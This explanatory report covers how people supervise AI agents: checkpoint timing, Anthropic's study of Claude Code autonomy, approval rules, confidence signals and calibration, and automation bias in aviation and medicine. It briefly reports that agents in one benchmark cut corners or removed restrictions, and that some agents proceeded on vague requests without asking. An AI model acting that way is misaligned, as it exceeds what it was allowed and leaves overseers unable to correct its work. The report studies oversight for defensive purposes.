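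If step 2 was wrong, a single check after step 10 means redoing nine steps, while a check after step 5 means redoing only four. If step 9 was wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only shortens the search for the mistake. The model weights each possibility by its probability and works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise total time.

Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a check only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Tasks were about 29% shorter when the agent's mistake came early and 2% shorter when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

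Checkpoints would help less with more reliable agents. Every task in the comparison contained a planted mistake, and the checkpoints were placed on the assumption that 7% to 12.5% of steps would fail. On a task without mistakes, the extra checks only take time. The model also assumes that a person who checks will find the mistake, although people missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents. It measures only time, so it treats a wrong payment as just a step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. For the recall, their result supports pausing after the first ten customers, when a mistake in the method would already be visible and still be easy to correct.

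### Anthropic's study of agent use

The largest study of how people divide their supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses data from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions, and a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company could not link these actions into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data, so Anthropic's model Claude classified it.

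Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code at the time asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Interruptions increased with experience too. Anthropic counted them by turn, a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

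Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The study lists these as the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it lacked | 32% |
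| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up an unclear or unfinished request | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help they had | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

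Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude can partly gauge its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

In the customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Overall, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. When Anthropic checked a sample of Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not. This error makes the involvement figures too high, but the figures also omit reviews in customers' own software, which Claude had no access to. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appear to have been security tests.

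### Whether more interruptions mean better supervision

Anthropic infers that experienced users have not given up oversight but now monitor the agent and step in when needed. The figures are also consistent with other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because those who approve everything automatically have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The trends in automatic approval and interruption are both averages over many users, so the people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt.

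Most interruptions were apparently not corrections. If 32% of experienced users' interruptions also supplied context or corrections, those users did so in about 3% of turns. This figure doesn't measure how many actions they should have stopped but missed. Suppose 50 turns in 1,000 contain an action that someone should stop. Users who interrupt 90 of the 1,000 turns might catch 45 of those actions or only two, and the interruption rate would be 9% in both cases.

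The detection rate is what matters, but it cannot be measured from ordinary session logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions but could identify only the errors that developers visibly corrected, not those they quietly worked around.

Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled. It treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among customers as good news. Both interpretations may be right, but if they are, the number of interventions does not measure how good the supervision is.

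In contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (3.0% to 3.2%). Different users and definitions could explain the discrepancy. Users in *SWE-chat* also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished its turn, which was far more often than they interrupted it.

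The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 also rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little reason to watch. Some noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight:

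- 69% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary;
- 52% check the result once the agent has finished;
- 51% set limits beforehand;
- 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring;
- 31% review changes step by step.

Many people evidently use more than one approach. Seventy per cent said they pay more attention to important or risky work, and 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the code and shipping it without reading any of it. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who say they interrupt the agent "when necessary" may miss times when they should.

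On this evidence, experienced developers still supervise their agents, mostly by checking results and reacting to visible problems. The evidence that they watch continuously is weak.

### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic argues that policymakers should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. In its view, such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the test should be whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without stopping, but the objection is sound for work like the kettle recall, where few people would read the 800th request as carefully as the first.

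The best argument for mandatory approval is that an action can't go ahead when nobody is there to review it, as it would if someone were only supposed to monitor it. Requiring approval for every action also works when the designer has sorted the actions badly, which is likely with a new agent whose failures nobody has seen yet. Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from programming, where people can test work and often undo it. Anthropic acknowledges that the move away from approvals may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Tang and colleagues add some support for approval, since their participants accepted much of what the agent did without further thought but almost always examined an action when a prompt explicitly asked them to.

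These arguments don't apply equally to all actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a rule that covers only those would produce eight approval requests per thousand actions, and Anthropic's objection about friction would largely disappear. Requiring approval for every action still makes sense for an agent that takes only a few serious actions, such as one that proposes five supplier payments a day, and during a new agent's first weeks, while staff learn how it fails.

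### Matching review to the task

Most tasks need a main form of review and a second one to catch what the main form misses.

| Kind of task | Main review | Second review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information for staff | Finished work, by sample | The agent's questions | A wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it |
| Writing code in a separate copy of the project | Plan | Finished work, with tests | Staff can still discard the code, but a wrong approach wastes all of it |
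| Many similar actions, such as the kettle recall | Plan, with the list of customers | Results for the first ten customers, then the totals | A mistake in the method repeats across the whole batch |
| A large payment, a permanent deletion or a sensitive message | Approval of the action | Finished work, to find patterns | Nobody can reliably undo it |
| Vague instructions or a matter of taste | The agent's questions, at the start | Finished work | Only the user knows what they want |
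| Entering personal data on unfamiliar websites | Approval before typing the data | Live supervision | A page can mislead the agent and the user |
| Any task by a newly installed agent | Approval of each action | Finished work | Nobody yet knows how the agent fails |

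## Confidence signals and how to test them

A confidence signal is any number or flag that helps estimate whether a refund is right. It lets the harness hold a doubtful $150 refund that would otherwise run automatically. The signal is useful only if it picks out the few bad refunds, since a person who checked them all would spend most of their time on good ones.

### Where the signals come from

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence. The harness prompts the model to end each proposal with the chance, from 0 to 100, that the refund is correct. This works even when the company can reach the model only through a vendor's interface. But the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect whatever led it to propose the refund. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120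 papers and reports that models tend to give high, rounded figures. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents become overconfident when they use tools that fetch noisy evidence, such as web search.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. If the vendor reveals these token probabilities, the harness can look up the probability the model gave "150" when it filled in the amount, or average the probabilities over the whole request. The harness can also show the model its own proposal, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the answer "True".

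The probability a model assigns to a piece of text partly measures its confidence in the wording. "Refund $150" and "Return $150 to the customer" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, and a long request gets a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens. A model may also assign a high probability to "150" because that figure appears on a forged receipt. Retraining can reverse the signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the token probabilities did worse than chance in two of three test environments, so a company should retest this signal whenever the model changes.

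To measure agreement, the harness has the model answer the same request several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers match. If eight of ten samples propose the same refund, the signal is 80%. Ten samples take ten times the compute of one answer. Researchers usually group text answers by meaning before counting, but this is harder with actions, because two different database queries may return the same records and the same command may have a different effect an hour later.

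Samples also miss the same errors. If the refund policy in the prompt is out of date, all ten will follow it. Using different models may not help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models predict the success of coding tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

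A trained verifier is a separate model that learns from past actions labelled right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new action is right. It may use the proposed action, the internal activity of the model that proposed it, or the record of the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, uses token probabilities from every step, while earlier methods typically used only those from the last step. A verifier needs many labelled cases and can fail on cases unlike them, such as a new kind of fraud. If the labels come from past approvals, the verifier learns to predict what reviewers approve, including bad refunds they approved by mistake.

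External checks compare an action with something outside the model. Tests can run the agent's code, and the harness can confirm that the customer has not already had a refund for the order. These checks are usually the most trustworthy signals, because neither a persuasive customer nor a confident model can change the order record. But they cover only what somebody thought to check, so a refund may match the order and still go to a customer who sent back an empty box.

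### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal is calibrated if its scores match how often the agent's actions are correct. For example, 80% of the refunds it scores at 80% should turn out to be correct. Ranking is the separate ability to score correct actions higher than incorrect ones, and it matters most when a designer wants to send the doubtful refunds to a person.

Suppose the company takes 20 past refunds, has an experienced supervisor establish which were right, and looks up the confidence the agent stated at the time. Fourteen were right. A calibration table groups them by stated confidence:

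| Stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The agent is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of refunds in each group, is 12.5 points. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), written as 0.125.

Now suppose the harness ignores the agent and assigns every refund a confidence of 70%. Since 14 of the 20 refunds were correct, this signal is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But it can't help separate correct refunds from incorrect ones, because they all get the same score.

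The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right action has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 14 right and 6 wrong refunds make 84 pairs. The agent gave the right refund the higher figure in 54 pairs, the same figure in 21 and a lower one in 9, so its AUROC is 64.5 ÷ 84, or 0.77. Giving every refund the same 70% scores 0.5, which is what random ranking would score on average.

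The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. For *n* actions, let *c* be the stated probability and *y* the result, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*c* − *y*)².

A lower score is better. At 95% confidence, a right refund adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The agent scores 0.186 and the flat signal scores 0.21, so the agent's figures are better by this measure even though they are less well calibrated.

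The company could correct the agent's figures by reading 95% as 90%, 80% as 60% and 60% as 40%. On these 20 refunds, that removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.165. But the refunds stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.77 and the harness is no better at finding the bad ones. An agent could also be badly calibrated and still sort the refunds perfectly, for example by giving 99% to every right refund and 98% to every wrong one.

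A risk-coverage curve shows what the ranking is worth in practice. Coverage is the share of actions that run automatically, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. Here are three points on the curve:

| Refunds that run automatically | Coverage | Risk with the agent's figures | Risk with a flat 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at 95% | 50% | 1 of 10, or 10% | 30% |
| Those at 80% or more | 75% | 3 of 15, or 20% | 30% |
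| All | 100% | 6 of 20, or 30% | 30% |

With the flat signal, the harness can only hold refunds at random, so on average 30% of the refunds that run are wrong, no matter how many it holds. The right row depends on the costs of mistakes and review. The curve counts a wrong $5 refund the same as a wrong $190 one, so a company may want to plot it in dollars.

Twenty refunds are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test would need several hundred, because in a group of five a single refund changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. A company should also test any correction on refunds it did not use to calculate that correction.

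### Why long tasks are harder

A refund is one decision, but an agent on a long task makes many, and the chances of getting each one right multiply, as in Zhou and colleagues' model of checkpoints. An agent that is justifiably 99% confident at each of 50 independent steps will still get at least one wrong in about 40% of tasks.

Steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the date of an order will probably get both the customer's eligibility and the amount wrong. When one mistake spoils several steps, the same number of failures falls in fewer runs, so more runs succeed. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no run contains more than one failure, to 99%, if all the steps succeed or fail together. A confidence of 99% for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove the general point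 with two steps that depend on the same coin toss, and conclude that confidence in single steps cannot establish the reliability of a whole run. Agents can also notice a failed step and retry it, in which case multiplying the confidence figures for each step gives too pessimistic an estimate.

A designer can instead ask the agent, at each step, for the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. The agent had up to six steps to look up and answer each of 300 questions, and it answered 66% correctly. Its estimates were on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all steps combined was 0.125, which does not show this change. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly but overestimated its chances by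 about 25 points early on and 61 points late, though the late figure is based on only 13 estimates.

An agent that is still searching at the last step usually fails. Only 2 of the 15 Qwen runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded. The harness can count steps without querying the model, and in this experiment the step count ranked runs almost as well as the agent's own estimates (AUROC 0.56 versus 0.59).

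The agent may also be doing the wrong task. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search for sources and write cited reports, one of them built on GPT-5.4. They removed details from the requests, such as the period or the place, or replaced technical terms with vaguer ones. The reports then met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. Checking the citations would therefore not have shown that a report answered the wrong question. The agents often failed to detect that something was missing, and when they did detect it, they often continued without asking.

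The harness also cannot determine from a single low confidence score why the agent is uncertain. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, but search when a fact is missing. For example, asking the customer will not help if the agent does not know the return period for kettles.

### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction turns a confidence signal of unknown quality into a rule with a known error rate, as long as certain assumptions hold. It produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains exactly one option, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks a person.

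Suppose a customer who bought several things writes "refund the blue one", and the model gives each item a probability. The company first collects 19 past requests for which it knows the item the customer meant, and records the probability the model gave that item. The second-lowest of these 19 probabilities, say 0.22, becomes the cut-off. For a new request, the agent makes a set of all items with a probability of at least 0.22. If the model gives a blue shirt 0.55 and a blue scarf 0.40, the set contains both, and the agent asks which one the customer meant. If it gives them 0.93 and 0.05, the set contains only the shirt, and the agent refunds it.

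The 90% comes from ranking the new request among the other 19 by the probability the model gave each request's right item. If the new request is drawn from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Its right item misses the cut-off only if the request ranks last or second to last, which happens 2 times in 20, so the set includes the right item 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. However, a poor model often gives the right item a low probability, which lowers the cut-off, lets more items into the set and makes the agent ask more often.

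*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this method in a system called KnowNo. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one to use. Google's language model PaLM 2 proposed four next steps, the software added "an option not listed here", and the model gave each of the five a probability. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using 400 example scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they took the lowest probability the model had given to any correct step in each example, so that the guarantee covered the whole task.

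In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the robot chose the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with 38% without help. But it met its target largely by asking for help, which it did in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because physical actions such as picking up an apple are harder to carry out than to choose. In a version of the kitchen test without a physical robot, the older model GPT-3.5 still met the target, but it needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

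The guarantee assumes that:

- new cases come from the same source as the examples, which a new product line or a new fraud would break;
- the person who helps gives the right answer, as the person in these experiments always did;
- the text given to the model describes the situation correctly;
- the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

The guarantee is also an average, so a system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 98% of the time on low-stakes items and much less often on high-stakes ones. Applying the method separately to each step of an agent's run gives a weak guarantee because the possible errors add up. If each of 50 steps has a 1% error rate, the method guarantees only that the whole run succeeds at least half the time. KnowNo avoids this by treating each task as a whole, but it needs examples of whole tasks with the correct action labelled at every step.

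### How well recent agents predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems from real projects. Separate copies of each model then estimated the chance of success after seeing either only the task or the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
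|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and seeing the finished code did not help them rank the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence. Estimates made during the work were little better. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a harness that escalated whenever confidence dropped would have escalated almost every run.

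Correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the fact cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is nearly perfect calibration. But this kind of correction doesn't change how the tasks rank, so the AUROC remained 0.58, barely better than picking tasks for review at random. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate also made them less overconfident. This lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad code, but lowered Claude's more for bad code. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although with 100 tasks that could be chance.

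These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The estimators also could not run code, which a company would normally allow. The experiment therefore tested a model's opinion without external checks, and the results suggest that such an opinion is a poor basis for deciding what to review.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara rewarded an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for estimates that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recordings of earlier runs in two text-based game worlds and a simulated shop, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In live runs in one of the game worlds, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the AUROC in the first few steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

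A much simpler predictor, using only the step number and the length of the agent's output, did about as well on the recordings and beat the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments. Before adopting a sophisticated signal, a company should compare it with data the harness already has, such as the number of steps, the amount of money involved and the age of the account.

The training mostly taught the agent to predict which tasks it would fail. It was still worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions could help identify difficult tasks to give to a person from the start, but they are less useful for deciding when to stop an agent that is already working.

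### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that can't judge its own chances might still notice that it lacks a piece of information. Anthropic's study of Claude Code counted the questions that Claude asked, but could not count those it should have asked. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both. They took 300 tasks, half of them programming and half database queries, and in each one removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent needed. It could recover them only by asking a simulated person. The results for database queries, with three attempts at each task, were:

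| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, the models asked about 24% to 36% of the gaps and solved 1% to 9% of the tasks, down from 67% to 85% with full information. The fall in solved tasks overstates the problem, since an agent that asks about three gaps out of four still fails. The share of gaps the models asked about is more informative, and even the best figure leaves about four in ten unnoticed or ignored. Because every task had gaps, the test does not measure how often these agents would ask needless questions when a request was complete.

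Most of the gaps were not apparent at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database request but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss the gaps that emerge during the work.

Agents that don't ask sometimes do worse than guess. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details and describes some that cut corners or removed restrictions. Software can decide when to ask instead of the model. For example, the model writes several programs, and the software asks the user whenever they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this leads to many unnecessary questions, while models that decide for themselves fail to ask necessary ones. *CONTRA* filters the questions before asking them, and it balanced these two problems better than three earlier methods with all four coding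 agents it was tested on. Trinh and colleagues also trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other.

### A tool classifier that was rarely unsure

A model can also be wrongly confident about which rule applies to an action. The refund company sorted its tools by hand, but an agent that connects to new services may find tools that nobody has sorted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes software that sorts them automatically. Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money, send something or delete something. The software then applies the user's rules for those categories. If the model's confidence in a label is below 0.6, the software asks the user instead of running the tool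 automatically.

Yan tested this on 120 tools that three people had labelled independently. The model's confidence fell below 0.6 for only 3 of them. Yan then simulated a rule that banned each category in turn. Without the confidence check, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. With the check, 11% could still run without review, so the check caught only about a fifth of these mistakes. It missed the rest because the model was confident in the wrong label. The check also raised the share of harmless tools needlessly held up from 4% to 7%.

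The test deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so an ordinary set of tools would probably produce fewer mistakes. But none of the descriptions was written to deceive the model, as a malicious tool's might be. Raising the threshold would catch more mistakes and cause more interruptions, but this test doesn't show how many more of each.

Agreement between repeated runs may be a better signal here. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. Five of the difficult tools got different action labels on different runs, while the labels for the clear ones never changed. Some of the unstable tools had confidence scores above 0.6, so repeating the runs revealed uncertainty that their scores didn't reflect. For a list this short, a company may not need a signal at all, since a person spending a minute per tool could check all 120 labels in two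 hours.

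## Automation bias in medicine, aviation and public decisions

When a doubtful refund reaches the supervisor, the agent has already proposed paying it. The supervisor may judge the case independently or go along with the agent. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and doctors who get advice from computers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can lead people to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

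### Two errors, and complacency

A person makes an error of commission by following a system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a supervisor might approve a bad refund because the agent proposed it. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem that the system did not flag, such as when the agent pays a bad refund automatically and the supervisor overlooks it in the day's log.

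Complacency is a related problem, in which people watch a system too little because they assume it is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

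### Proposed causes

Checking a computer's advice takes effort, and the advice usually turns out to be right. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who ran some of the best-known experiments, told Aviation Today (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. Skitka also compared the computer to a colleague. People tend to work less hard and feel less responsible in a group than alone, and they may do the same when they share a task with a machine. They may also defer to the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

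People trust the advice more each time it turns out to be right, and they then shift their attention to other work. They also overlook rare things, even when they are looking for them. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Some of this reliance is reasonable. If advice is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes five minutes, someone who checks everything spends more than eight hours checking for each mistake they find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistake would do, and people easily forget this once they are used to skipping the check.

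### Simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same task with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

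Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that had no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the events.

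According to the published abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the twelve events the aid got wrong, but according to the NASA report, the aided group did better over the whole session, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly compared with 83.7. The aided students handled about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events correctly and about six fewer of the other twelve. If a mistake on one of those twelve were more than about twice as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

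Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Almost all shut down the engine, although they later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

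People who follow wrong advice may have weighed the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written description of an emergency in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other, and told them how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that when people followed wrong advice in the simulator, it was mostly because they hadn't checked. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people can look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

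### Radiologists given wrong ratings

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

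| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. No one rated the images without a suggestion, so part of each gap may exist because right suggestions helped. A product that was wrong on 30% of images would also be unlikely to reach a hospital.

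*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured both the help and the harm from AI advice by having participants interpret X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The harm may have been smaller than in the mammogram study partly because participants had already committed to an answer.

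### Clinicians and language models

Language models can produce equally fluent arguments for wrong and right diagnoses, so researchers have begun to repeat these experiments with them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were all correct for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

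Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the score averages all six cases, the effect on the three with flawed recommendations was probably larger, about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. As with the mammograms, some of the difference reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from flawed advice.

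A second trial from Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians received wrong recommendations in three of six cases. Those who also saw cues about the model's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The trial had no group that received only correct advice, so it measures how much the cues helped but not how large the bias was.

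Researchers planted the errors in both trials, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that GPT-4 made by itself. In that study, 101 US radiologists reviewed 20 real cases, and the model was wrong on four to seven of them, depending on how it presented its answer. Radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came at the top of a ranked list of five. Some radiologists would probably have made the same mistake unaided, and these figures come from only a few cases.

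Even so, the radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning from the model were 12 points more accurate overall than those who worked without it. They also repeated about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses, so a team can show automation bias and still be more accurate with a model than without one.

Explanations do not reliably protect people from an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. Most of this research uses written cases, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, tested an assistant that made suggestions while the physician was talking to the patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

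Human review worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these when supervising the model, and their assessments contained fewer errors than those made without it. Many of the invented details were mild and easy to check, such as a wrong assumption about the patient's sex. Review appears to work well when the reviewer knows the subject and has the relevant facts available.

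### Expertise, training and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that teams are susceptible too. Later studies mostly support these conclusions, if "prevent" means "remove completely". When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study rated images correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half correctly.

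Skitka tested training with 144 students in the flight simulator, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they must. A third learned about automation bias, its two errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the lesson about bias made a statistically reliable difference, reducing these errors by about a third compared with the first group. None of the three kinds of training changed how often students missed events that the aid didn't announce. The experiment didn't measure how often students ignored correct instructions, so those who learned about the bias may also have done that more.

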